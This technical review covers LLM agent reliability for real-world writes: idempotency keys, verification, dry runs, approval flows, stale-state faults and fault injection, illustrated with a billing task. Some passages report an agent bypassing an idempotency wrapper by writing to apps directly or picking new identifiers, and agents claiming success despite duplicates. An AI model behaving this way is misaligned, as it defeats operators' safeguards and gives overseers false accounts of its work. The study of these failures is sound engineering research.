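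A status query returns the outcome of one particular request, whereas with a read-back the agent has to infer it from a list. After a timeout, a status query is useful only if it distinguishes a request that has failed permanently from one that is still waiting. Li simulated an ideal status query using a layer that had information about requests in progress and blocked repeats of any that would later take effect. Under late commits with a 90-second delay, exactly-once success rose from 39% to 100%. Across all the faults it reached only 87%, mainly because of redelivery. A similar layer with perfect information about the current state, but none about waiting requests, reached 80%.

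### Checking first

Even without help from the service, a harness can check whether an action worked before repeating it. The wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* pauses after an ambiguous error, then tests whether the intended result is there. If it is, the wrapper reports success. If it isn't, the wrapper repeats the write once with the same key. If the test returns "unknown", the wrapper doesn't repeat the write.

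At the highest fault rate, this cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% in one task and from 76% to 20% in the other, with 25 runs for each figure. A separate comparison on the first task suggests that the check accounted for most of the reduction. Repeating without a check led to duplicates in about 42% of runs and success in 58%. Checking and never repeating led to duplicates in 20% and success in 80%, while the full wrapper led to duplicates in 28% and success in 72%. The paper treats the last two results as comparable. But an agent that never repeats can't replace a lost request, so this result would probably not hold where most failures are lost requests.

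The baseline agent in that experiment was told to retry blindly, which left a lot of room for improvement. Li built a similar check without the keys and tested it on models that were free to check for themselves. The exactly-once success rate stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, and rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models tested. Adding five sentences of reliability advice to the instructions had similarly little effect on the two stronger models but raised the weakest to 67%.

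Software layers that automatically retry requests are common, and they can cause duplicate actions. When Li made the harness silently retry timeouts and server errors up to three times, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. All four models scored within a few points of each other because the duplicates existed before any model could check for them.

The guard had a less obvious drawback, which came from telling the model that it would verify any identical retry. Under late commits, GPT-6 Sol then asked the human operator for help in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and checked and retried in 88% instead of 59%. The guard's check can't detect a request in progress either, so the model's late-commit duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Li recommends attaching keys without telling the model, or saying that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it. The guard still raised the weakest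 model's exactly-once success rate from 59% to 76%.

### Waiting

Waiting before the check works well if the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking reached 99% exactly-once success, compared with the 93% that Li measured for keys with the guard under the same fault. Waiting one minute, less than the delay, gave only 43%.

The picture changes when the delay varies from 40 seconds to two hours:

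| Remedy | Exactly-once success | Average simulated time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait up to 5 minutes | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait up to 15 minutes | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait up to 1 hour | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys and guard | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

The request took effect within an hour in 82% of these cases. In the rest, every repeated write produced a duplicate. The exact percentages depend on the spread of delays, which Li chose.

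### Who should assign the key

LIMBO's agents used keys well, but the agent in a pilot by Trofimov and Novikov did not. They took 17 failures from recorded AppWorld runs, replayed each one up to the block of code that had failed, and let the small open model gpt-oss-20b continue from there. A wrapper required an identifier for each operation and returned the stored result if the model reused an identifier.

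The model did harm in 6 of the 17 episodes without the wrapper and in 5 with it. It often bypassed the wrapper by writing to the apps directly, and when the researchers blocked that route, harm occurred in 7 episodes. These differences are too small to mean anything. The wrapper brought no clear improvement because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote its code. In one variant, the researchers set correct identifiers for the calls that the failed block had made. The wrapper reported a conflict on finished work three times, and each time the model got around it by choosing a new identifier.

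A LIMBO agent typically repeats one call soon after a timeout, with the original call and its key still in the history, so it only needs to copy the key. The agent in the pilot rewrote a whole program and had to work out which new lines corresponded to finished operations. LIMBO's main results come mostly from frontier models, whereas the pilot used one small model and one prompt. The pilot also counted all harm, including wrong orders that no key could have prevented, so it doesn't show that keys fail. It does show that a model may not preserve keys when its code changes.

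The harness could instead derive the key from the content of each call. Trofimov and Novikov checked how this would have worked on 30 recorded recoveries that had done harm. Depending on how strictly they compared the arguments, 100 to 118 of the 132 harmful writes matched an earlier successful call. In 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, every harmful write matched. But the same rule matched at least 250 writes that the tasks required, across 30 episodes. For example, an agent that had emptied a shopping cart had to add the same product again for its next order, and a harness that blocked the repeated call would have left the cart incomplete.

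Adding the time doesn't fully solve this. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* uses a key that combines the agent, the type of action, its content and a time interval. If a restarted agent recalculates the key after the interval has ended, the repeated action gets a new key. Two genuine $40 orders within one interval get the same key.

The harness is therefore the better place to assign keys, but it should take them from the task's records. In the billing task, the harness saves one key for each invoice before the first attempt and attaches it to every later one, even if the model supplies a different key. Li also recommends fixing one key per intended write, though the study didn't test this. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) propose listing the fields that make up the key in the tool's description. The key for a charge could then include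 the invoice number but not the memo, which a model may reword.

It is harder to tell a repeat from a new action when an agent decides for itself what to send. If it emails the same customer twice in an afternoon, there may be no invoice or order to show whether the second email is a repeat. The model then has to mark when it is starting a new operation, and the harness can only make sure that retries of that operation keep the same idempotency key.

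### No duplicate, but is the work done?

A firm can eliminate duplicates and still not know whether its customers have been charged. Two studies from this autumn measure this gap. In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues ran every task twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with a fault and once without, to distinguish agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover. The two small Llama models in the study completed 83.5% of the tasks when there was no fault, but recovered from a lost acknowledgement in only 46.7% of those completed tasks.

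Keys helped only where the service checked them. The harness attached a key to every write, but only three of the twelve services checked it. On those three, recovery was 100% with no duplicates. Across all twelve, recovery was 42.8% with plain retries and 53.5% with keys, a difference that could be due to chance. When the test was repeated with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovery was 21.5% with plain retries, 33.2% with keys that most services ignored, and 97.2% when all twelve services checked the keys. In that last case there were no duplicates, but 21 of 762 tasks still failed. In 17 of them, the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool. In the other four, the service correctly suppressed the duplicate, but the model then failed to finish the task.

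The timing of the fault mattered even more. Sah and colleagues tested four tasks with multi-step writes. When the fault occurred before anything had changed, about 77% of attempts recovered, whichever method was used. When it occurred partway through a write, plain retries and keys recovered none, and checking before repeating recovered 26%, all in one task. When the write was completed but its acknowledgement was lost, plain retries recovered 43%, keys 46% and checking 75%.

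An idempotency key for a whole call doesn't record which of its steps have finished. Li's proposition avoids this problem by assuming that the service resumes an interrupted batch, but these services didn't. Detecting the half-finished state wasn't always enough either. In one task, the interrupted operation left a lock file that made every later attempt fail, and the agent's recovery method couldn't remove it.

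Xu studied what information an agent's harness has after a crash, using 96 recorded responses from two models and running 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. The full version of the harness records each action before sending it, attaches a key that the service uses to recognize repeats, and queries the service after a restart to check whether the action took effect. This version repeated none of 200 actions after crashes and duplicate deliveries, compared with 117 of 200 for each of three simpler versions.

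Xu then removed parts of the full version. Removing either the query after a restart or the record of actions caused no duplicates. But without the query, the harness could not determine whether the write had taken effect in any of the 100 crashes that followed a completed write. Without the record, none of the 170 completed writes had a final entry on the agent's side, and only 200 of 300 recoveries succeeded, compared with 300 of 300 for the full version.

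Xu's result doesn't contradict Li's proposition, which applies only if the agent keeps resending a request until it gets an answer. Xu's harness reports an unfinished action as ambiguous and doesn't resend it. An idempotency key prevents a resent request from repeating the action, but the outcome stays unknown until someone resends the request or checks its status. Resending isn't always the right choice. If the first request never arrived and the customer cancelled the order during the crash, resending would make an unwanted charge. A status query would show whether the first request went through without risking that charge.

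All this bookkeeping slows the full version to about 42 actions per second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest one. The full version also marks an action as finished only after it has saved the evidence, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The study is a preprint by one author, who also built the simulated service, and its thousands of trials reuse only 24 cases.

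### Undoing a duplicate

An agent can compensate for a duplicate charge with another write, such as a refund, though the charge still counts as a duplicate. Trofimov and Novikov point out that compensation also requires knowing which writes took effect. The agent may therefore never refund a duplicate that commits late.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups related writes and uses compensation only for those that can be undone. In the billing task, it would make the charges immediately and refund them if a later step failed. It would hold the receipts, which can't be unsent, until the rest of the group had settled.

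The researchers tested this on 500 emails that should never have gone out, because the work they belonged to failed or was abandoned. A system that relied on compensation alone sent 400 of them. Atomix sent none, and both systems delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out. Two older methods also sent none of the unwanted emails, but they needed more code written specifically for the mail tool. Atomix's result depends on correct labels. When the researchers labelled the email as reversible, 300 of the 500 were sent.

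In a test using GPT-4.1 on customer service tasks, where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted changes. Replaying from a checkpoint completed 16, and the other methods managed at most 7%. Atomix didn't finish the other 13 tasks cleanly, though a firm should expect a far lower fault rate than the one tested.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested protection against duplicates only within a single running program, so they don't claim that each action takes effect exactly once after crashes across several machines. Atomix also can't send several emails as a single all-or-nothing step. If the first receipt is sent but the mail service keeps rejecting the second, Atomix stops and records which email was sent and which failed. A person then has to decide what to do about the customer who already has a receipt.

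## What does a dry run show before anything is changed?

A dry run lists the changes an agent would make without letting any of them take effect, so a person or a program can find an extra charge before anyone is billed. Idempotency keys and refunds, by contrast, deal with a duplicate after the agent has sent the request. How much can be learned from the list depends on which parts of the system actually run to produce it.

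### What really runs

The simplest dry run carries out no part of any write. A program compares the current state with the desired one and lists the differences. Terraform does this for servers and networks. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the existing objects, compares it with a configuration in which an engineer has described the desired result, and proposes changes that would make the two match. Somebody has to write down the desired result in advance. For the month's billing, that could be a list of invoices that should each have one charge, and the plan would contain the invoices that don't have one yet.

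In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the real server handles the dry run. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that when a client marks a request as a dry run, the server fills in missing fields, validates the request, applies its usual rules and returns the finished object without storing it. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* recommends this to check that a specification is valid. A payment company with such a mode could report that a customer number doesn't exist, which a plan computed elsewhere might miss.

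Checking a request can itself change something. *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design proposal for dry runs, gives the example of quota checks, which adjust the remaining quota with each request. The proposal therefore has Kubernetes signal to the built-in checks when a request is only a dry run.

A database can make the change and then discard it. The program opens a transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all), runs the update, reads how many rows it altered, and rolls the transaction back. The count is real because the update actually ran, but the rollback undoes only the database changes, so any email the program sent along the way has still gone out.

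*Dry-Run*, a tutorial on agent design, suggests such a transaction as an improvement on its own method, which asks a language model to predict an action's effects. Its printed results show the weakness of these predictions. The model estimated that a deletion would affect about 1,000 rows, without a database to count them in. It also rated emailing 50 customers as easier to undo than adding a line to a notes file, scoring them 1 and 2 for difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5.

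In other dry runs, the agent itself works through the task, but the harness intercepts its tool calls. The library described in ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* returns a placeholder with the tool's name and arguments instead of running the tool. It still checks the developer's permission rules, so the developer also learns which calls the rules would have blocked. This mode intercepts every tool that the developer has placed under the library's control. If that includes the tool for listing customers, the billing agent receives a placeholder instead of the customers and can't plan any charges. The dry run should therefore let reads through and return placeholders only for writes.

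GitHub's *Staged Mode* lets developers preview what a workflow containing an AI agent would change. The agent completes its analysis of a real event, but each issue, comment or pull request it would create appears only in the preview. Developers can also preview one type of write while the others take effect.

GitHub only lists the skipped writes. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps them so that it can later carry out exactly those writes. Messages and other external actions wait in an "outbox", which records each one's destination, content, permission status and idempotency key, along with the earlier results it draws on. File changes go into a separate layer that the agent can read, and the real files stay unchanged. Cordon then checks all the held writes together and either releases or discards them.

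The wording of a command may not reveal its effects, so Cordon runs commands on a copy of the working files. It blocks network access by default and records which files the command creates, changes or deletes. In one test, a helper command that looked routine added data to the remote login settings, and Cordon detected this from the change to the copy. A firm could copy its billing system in the same way, with test accounts instead of real cards and a mail server that delivers nothing.

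### What the preview should list

*Dry-run & Idempotency*, a specification for command-line tools, requires every command that modifies state to offer a dry run describing each action with its exact parameters. Its example also names each action's target and marks whether the action is reversible. GitHub's preview adds a count of the planned operations and shows every field the agent has filled in, including the full text.

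For a change to an existing record, the preview also needs the old value. If it shows only "Set the monthly fee to $40", the reader can't see that the fee would drop from $400. In the billing task, a useful preview would list the invoice number, customer and amount for each charge, the recipient and text of each receipt, and the ticket's title and, if the ticket already exists, its old status. It would also total each kind of write and include a warning that receipts can't be recalled.

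An empty preview is also useful because it can show that nothing is left to change. Terraform can report to other software whether a plan contains changes, contains none, or failed. If a scheduler starts the month's billing again after the first run has finished, a plan based on unpaid invoices should be empty. Three new charges in the plan would be a reason to stop, although an invoice may also still be listed as unpaid because its charge is waiting in a queue.

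### Six charges where three were ordered

Suppose the agent's program reads the customer list, hits an error, reads the list again and appends the second reading to the first. It now has six entries for three customers. The preview shows this before any money moves:

| Write | Task | Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | 3, for $120 | 6, for $240 |
| Receipts | 3 | 6 |
| Tickets | 1 | 1 |
| All writes | 7 | 13 |

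Each charge looks correct by itself, with a real customer, an open invoice and the right amount. A reviewer who reads the lines one by one could approve all six. Comparing the number of charges with the task exposes the error, and the harness can reject the plan before any customer's balance changes.

The expected count has to come from a source other than the agent's list, such as the firm's invoice records or the manager's original order. If the harness counted the entries in the agent's list, the expected count and the dry run's count would both be six, even if the list were wrong.

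The comparison should go invoice by invoice, because a wrong plan can have the right total. An agent that charges the first customer twice and forgets the third still plans three charges for $120. If *r*ᵢ is the number of charges that invoice *i* requires and *p*ᵢ is the number in the preview, the plan passes only if *p*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ for every invoice. Here *r* is (1, 1, 1) and *p* is (2, 1, 0), so the first and third invoices fail.

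A fixed threshold is a poorer test. In the system that Pan and Hou describe, a preview returns the projected change and a risk level. The level rises by one step if a batch has more than five items, and actions at "high" or above need approval. If charging a card starts at "medium" and no other rule applies, a batch of six charges needs approval and a batch of three does not, so the rule would catch the doubled list of three customers. With only two customers, the doubled list would produce four charges, which the agent could make without approval.

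What the comparison can catch depends on the type of dry run. A server that checks requests one at a time might pass all six charges, because it stores none of them and can't detect that the fourth repeats the first. A plan computed from the invoice records would contain only three charges, but it wouldn't test the program with the faulty list. Intercepting the agent's calls and counting them reveals the fault.

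### From rehearsal to live run

For the billing task, the whole procedure has four steps:

1. The harness rehearses the task in dry-run mode and saves the planned writes.
2. A program compares the plan with the invoice records, line by line.
3. The bookkeeper reads the plan and approves it.
4. The harness carries out the saved plan without asking the model to do the task again.

The last step matters because a model can respond differently to the same instructions. If the agent starts over after the approval, it may make writes the bookkeeper has not seen.

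Terraform lets engineers save a plan as a file. When they pass that file to the command that makes the changes, Terraform carries out the plan without asking for confirmation, because passing the file counts as approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. They can't add planning options at that point, since the file already contains the final decisions. If they pass no file, Terraform makes a new plan and asks them to approve it. HashiCorp advises checking the final plan again, because someone may have changed the system since an earlier preview.

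Pan and Hou apply the same principle to single tool calls. When a call needs approval, their system saves its name, parameters, targets and risk assessment. After approval, the system continues from this saved version, so the parameters can't change in between. The agent can work on something else while it waits.

GitHub recommends a different procedure, in which developers review the preview, adjust the prompt, repeat this until the output looks right, and then turn staged mode off. The next live run starts the agent afresh, so its writes may differ from those in the last preview. This is a sensible way to test a workflow that will handle many future events, but it doesn't let anyone approve a particular set of charges.

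In the billing example, the firm corrects the program that read the list twice and does another dry run, which produces a plan with seven writes. The harness saves an idempotency key with each write and lets only one process claim the plan. The plan also needs to make each receipt conditional on the customer's charge going through. The firm should also protect the plan file, since it would contain customers' details. HashiCorp warns that Terraform's saved plans contain sensitive values in readable form.

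### Why the tool must enforce the mode

If the charge tool itself is in dry-run mode, a charge request returns a placeholder whatever the model does. A developer could instead write "This is a dry run, do not charge anyone" in the prompt, but the tool would still work, and the model would have to follow the instruction at every step. Compaction might also drop the instruction from the history, and a small model that Woo and colleagues tested ignored a similar one. Other models may follow it more reliably, but a single lapse would charge a real card.

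A dry-run mode has to cover every route to the outside world. GitHub's staged mode handles all the built-in types of write, but a custom job, such as one that posts to Slack, receives only a variable that signals the mode. If the developer forgets to make the job's code check that variable, the dry run posts a real message. Kubernetes takes a safer approach and processes a dry run only if every check that users have added is declared to have no side effects in that mode. Chen and colleagues' Cordon likewise rejects a tool that can't describe its effects, or records the call as a breach of its boundary.

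A firm can add a second safeguard by giving the dry run a credential that can list charges but not create them. If a programmer forgets to make the code check for dry-run mode, an attempted charge then produces an error instead of a payment.

Rules in ordinary code offer less protection if they depend on a model's judgement. The agent in the *Dry-Run* tutorial blocks any action that the model rates 4 or higher for irreversibility. The model gave a marketing email to 50,000 subscribers a rating of 2, so the rule didn't block it, even after the tutorial lowered the threshold to 3. When the model was called again as a safety reviewer, it did stop the email, but in that role it had also stopped the agent from adding a harmless line to a notes file. A fixed label on the mail tool would have been more reliable than either judgement.

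### Evidence that previews reduce harm

No published experiment seems to have compared the same agents on the same tasks with and without a preview and counted the harmful writes. The case for dry runs therefore rests on engineering practice and on arguments such as the arithmetic above. A few studies do test parts of the procedure.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, including leaks of secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions. The agent did the damage in all 45 when no defence was in place. Nine types of existing defence, each tested on five of the workflows, stopped 14 cases, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a clean-up command stayed inside the folder it had permission to change, but Cordon stopped it because the held deletions exceeded the limit for a single task.

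The result supports checking the whole set of planned writes together, as the invoice comparison does. But the researchers designed the workflows themselves, built their own versions of the competing defences, and used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. None of the risks was a duplicated charge or email, and programmed rules determined what was blocked, not people reading a preview.

Pan and Hou tested the same model on 50 business tasks, and its success rate rose from 64% with conventional tools to 88% with theirs. The preview can't explain much of this gain, because the new tools also changed how the agent searched for records, chose between them and recovered from errors. Only 25 of the 85 tools in their system offered a preview. The number of tasks with invented or wrong identifiers fell from 14 to 2, which suggests that better searching explains much of the gain.

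The closest thing to a controlled test of approval is *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026). Each time an agent proposed a tool call, the researchers' software randomly either carried it out directly or sent it to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, for review. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Because this choice was random for every call, the researchers can estimate how much reviewing a particular kind of call changes the chance that the whole task succeeds.

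In simulated customer service for a shop, review helped an agent based on GPT-5 nano with both reads and writes. The estimated gains were clearly positive for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. The researchers also ran nine rules 456 times each, with each rule sending only one family of calls for review, and all nine estimated gains were positive. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing reads made almost no difference on average, though it helped with calls for account details.

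A second set of tasks on a simulated phone showed similar variation. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to build a timestamp raised the task score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). Reviewing the broader group of time and calculation calls raised it by 1.8 points, and the interval included zero. Sawarni and colleagues did not correct these intervals for the large number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

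The experiment shows that a check before execution can improve results, and that it helps some actions more than others, but it doesn't show that a dry run would do the same. The reviewer judged one proposed call at a time and never received a list of all the planned writes. It could also replace a bad call with a better one, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger model doing some of the work. The agents used fairly small models, and the experiment measured task success, not damage avoided.

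Studies of human reviewers are less encouraging. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work was either correct, visibly broken or defective with no obvious sign. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only general checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but consequential errors in a detailed list of an agent's steps. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

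Participants in these studies judged work that an agent had produced, not changes waiting for approval, so the findings may not carry over fully. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticises controlled research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks. Still, a bookkeeper checking a preview of 13 plausible lines faces much the same difficulty. The program should therefore do the counting and show the mismatch, leaving the bookkeeper to judge what only a person can, such as whether a customer agreed to the charge.

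### The cost in time and attention

In the Cordon experiment, the average task took 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds when an automatic policy approved every request, an increase of 23%. There was about one approval per workflow. Excluding the time spent waiting for approvals, protected tasks finished roughly a quarter faster than unprotected ones, and the agents used fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to risky runs that ended early. This can't fully explain the savings, because token use was lowest under the policy that approved everything. On two sets of ordinary tasks, Cordon didn't reduce the success rate. Pan and Hou's agent took 4.6 seconds per task instead of 3.1, but the preview accounts for only part of the difference.

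The few seconds a dry run takes hardly matter for a monthly bill, but the time a person spends reading the preview might. Suppose a bookkeeper needs three minutes to read a preview, and cleaning up after a doubled billing run takes an hour. If the bookkeeper notices every doubled plan, reading the previews saves time overall when more than one run in 20 would go wrong. If the bookkeeper notices only half of them, the figure rises to one in ten. Most firms would hope for fewer failures than that, in which case reading every preview takes more time than it saves. The automatic comparison takes almost no time, so it is worth doing on every run. Writes that can't be undone can justify a person's time even at much lower failure rates.

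How much human review an agent needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 29.6% of cases and the other in 39.2%, about a third more.

Unnecessary interruptions are also a problem. *ReplayRCA* (2026) sets up a test in which a model supervises an agent and must decide before every irreversible action whether to step in. Stepping in when the agent would have succeeded counts against the supervisor, as does letting a mistake through. In Pan and Hou's system, the rules raised the risk level of about 18% of writes on average. Pan and Hou counted 23 unnecessary increases among 1,247 writes in four weeks, which they report as under 2%. However, an 18% rate implies that the rules raised the risk level of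 roughly 230 writes, so about one in ten of those increases was unnecessary.

A firm can limit these interruptions by letting small, reversible plans that match the task go ahead automatically. The bookkeeper then reviews only plans that don't match the task, exceed a set amount or include an irreversible action. In the billing task, the bookkeeper would have to review every month's plan just because it sends receipts, which can't be undone. The firm can avoid this by approving the receipts' wording once and letting the harness send one for each confirmed charge.

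## When does a dry run mislead?

A dry run predicts what a live run will do, but the prediction can become wrong after the bookkeeper reads it. Suppose the preview lists a $40 charge for each of three customers, and the third pays by bank transfer while the plan waits for approval. If the harness then carries out the saved plan, that customer pays twice.

### When the system changes after the preview

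Programmers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use fault when a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, published the first study of such faults in language-model agents. They took 66 tasks from simulated banking, chat, travel and office environments and examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each. In 56 of them, an early call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. Each of these tasks gives a fault the opportunity to occur, but the count doesn't show how often anything changes between the two calls. A July review of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers on these faults.

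In Lilienthal and Hong's chat environment, the gap between two such calls averaged 1.7 seconds. Waiting for a person's approval can stretch it to hours. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of its budget. Request A goes to a person for approval, and request B spends a credit while A waits. If the software relies on its original check of A, spending reaches 11 credits and exceeds the limit. The paper's remedy is to check the budget again when the approval arrives, unless the software reserved the credit in advance.

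*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reproduces the fault with live model calls. One session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. Before that change was approved, a second session got approval for its own change and updated the file. When the first session's change was approved, the software rechecked the requester, the file and the permission, but not whether the file had changed, and it overwrote the newer version. The paper reports only one such run, so it shows that the fault can happen but not how often.

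Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies on an agent based on GPT-4o. Rewording the user's request to discourage check-then-act plans reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences. Fusing two calls into one cut the gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. None of these remedies would help much when a plan waits overnight for a bookkeeper's approval, because the approval and the charge can't be fused into one call.

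### Checking again at the moment of the write

A saved plan fixes which writes the harness will make, but the system can still change before the harness makes them. The harness can save each record's version number with the plan and send it with the write. The service then refuses the write if the record's version number has changed. HTTP's If-Match header and the resourceVersion field in Kubernetes both work this way.

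The service has to compare the numbers in the same step as the write. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on a PostgreSQL database with sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation, such as restarting a job or revoking a role. A second program made its change between the check and the write. An agent that checked before writing made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same share as an agent that never checked. Harmful changes seem to have made up five of the eleven test conditions, also 45.5%, so the early check apparently caught none of them.

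Three kinds of check inside the write let no unsafe write through in these trials, but they differed in how much legitimate work they blocked:

| What the database checks as it writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Trials in which the task was safely done |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record's version changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the stated conditions still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

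In the billing task, a version check would refuse the third charge if someone had corrected the customer's phone number in the same record. A condition such as "invoice INV-1043 is unpaid" would allow the charge. But conditions protect only against the hazards somebody wrote down. If nobody wrote "the order is not cancelled", the service would charge for a cancelled order. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, and all five got through.

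The harness should supply the version number, because models sometimes get it wrong. When the check used the number in the model's proposal, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when it used the number the harness had recorded. Most of the trouble came from one small model, Phi-4-mini, which wrote a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. If the record had since reached the version the model wrote, the check passed.

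An approval can also go out of date. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which concerns coding agents, treats an approval as a single-use receipt that names the approver, the action, the target and the version. Approval of one version of a plan doesn't cover the next, and permission to act on a test system doesn't extend to the live one. After a refused write, the harness therefore has to produce a new preview and ask again.

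### When the model chooses differently

If the harness asks the model to do the task again after approval, the second plan may differ from the approved one. Zheng and colleagues collected proposals from four small models twice, on different hardware, with the same scenarios and random seeds. Each model chose the same action both times in 96 to 100% of cases. The details matched less often. Llama-3.2-3B gave the same version number in only 57% of cases and Phi-4-mini in 61%.

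Even a small chance of a different decision at each step adds up over a plan. If an agent has a 96% chance of repeating each of the seven billing decisions, and the decisions are independent, the whole plan matches the preview only 0.96⁷ ≈ 75% of the time. Many of the mismatches might be harmless, such as a reworded receipt, but the bookkeeper hasn't approved any of them.

Replaying the saved plan removes this difference because the model makes no new choices, but it also means the model can't react to what happens. If the payment company declines the second customer's card, a harness that works through the list may still send that customer a receipt. The harness should stop at an unexpected response or skip the writes that depend on it. If the model then proposes a new write, that write needs its own preview.

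### Placeholder answers

Later steps often need something that only a real write can produce. Suppose each receipt must include the bookkeeper's ticket number. In a dry run the ticket doesn't exist, so the tool returns a placeholder such as "DRY-RUN". The agent might copy the placeholder into the receipt, invent a plausible number, or treat it as a failure and try to open the ticket again. If it tries again, the preview lists two tickets, though a live run would have created one.

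A dry run can also mislead when its placeholders imitate success. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberate fault in which a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation but leaves it as it was. A dry run creates the same situation if it returns realistic placeholders for writes but reads live data. A careful agent that checks for each charge after requesting it finds none and may request it again, so the preview contains a duplicate caused by the dry run itself. A careless agent that never checks produces a cleaner preview.

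The dry run can avoid this if its reads include the planned writes, so that a list of charges shows the three the agent has just simulated. Cordon does something similar for files by letting the agent read them back from a separate layer. The plan can store the ticket number as a reference, such as "the number returned by step 1", which the harness replaces with the real number during the live run. If a later decision depends on an answer nobody can predict, splitting the task is safer. The harness opens the ticket for real, then previews the receipts.

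Even a good placeholder shows only one possible path. Each of the three charges can succeed or be declined, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations, and a dry run in which every charge succeeds covers only one. GitHub's staged mode can also mislead when it applies to only some actions. If a developer previews pull requests but leaves comments live, the agent could post a real comment about a pull request that exists only in the preview.

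### Faults that a dry run never meets

A dry run sends no real writes, which is its main limitation for detecting duplicates. It can't reproduce a lost confirmation, a charge that commits late, or a charge that the network delivers twice.

Suppose a live run makes 20 writes, and each has an independent 1% chance of an ambiguous outcome. The probability that a run meets at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

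So about 18% of live runs have at least one ambiguous outcome, and a dry run has none, however often the firm repeats it. The 1% is an assumption, and real faults tend to cluster. If the payment company has problems for an hour, a few runs may have many ambiguous outcomes while most have none. The 18% doesn't include redelivery, because the agent receives an ordinary confirmation in that case.

How much this matters depends on the type of fault. If each of 20 writes has a 1% chance of an ambiguous outcome, a run will average 0.2 ambiguous outcomes. At the rates Li measured for frontier models, that would mean one duplicate in about 1,000 runs if all of them were lost acknowledgements, and one in about nine runs if all were late commits. The dry run could be identical and show no faults in both cases.

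A dry run can show that each planned charge has an idempotency key, but not that the payment company will honour it. Trofimov and Novikov make the same distinction in their catalogue of eight ways an agent's effects go wrong. They list a dry run as a remedy for effects released too early, such as a job offer sent before anyone has approved the hire. For duplicated effects, they list an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeat.

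Watching the first live runs closely is a slow substitute. With the numbers above, a firm would need 15 live runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one ambiguous outcome, and that one might be easy.

### Causing the faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing failures and recording what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running these experiments on agents at least monthly.

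For the billing task, the firm needs a test copy of its systems. A small program between the tools and the test services then interferes with one write per run, in one of four ways:

- It discards the request and reports a timeout.
- It lets the write take effect but discards the confirmation.
- It reports a timeout and releases the request 90 seconds later.
- It delivers the request twice and returns one confirmation.

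Testing each of the seven writes with each of the four faults takes 28 runs. The test services must count the effects, because Li found that agents usually report success even after a duplicate. The whole set must be run more than once, since the model's choices vary. Even if a fault causes no duplicates in 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10%, the upper 95% confidence limit.

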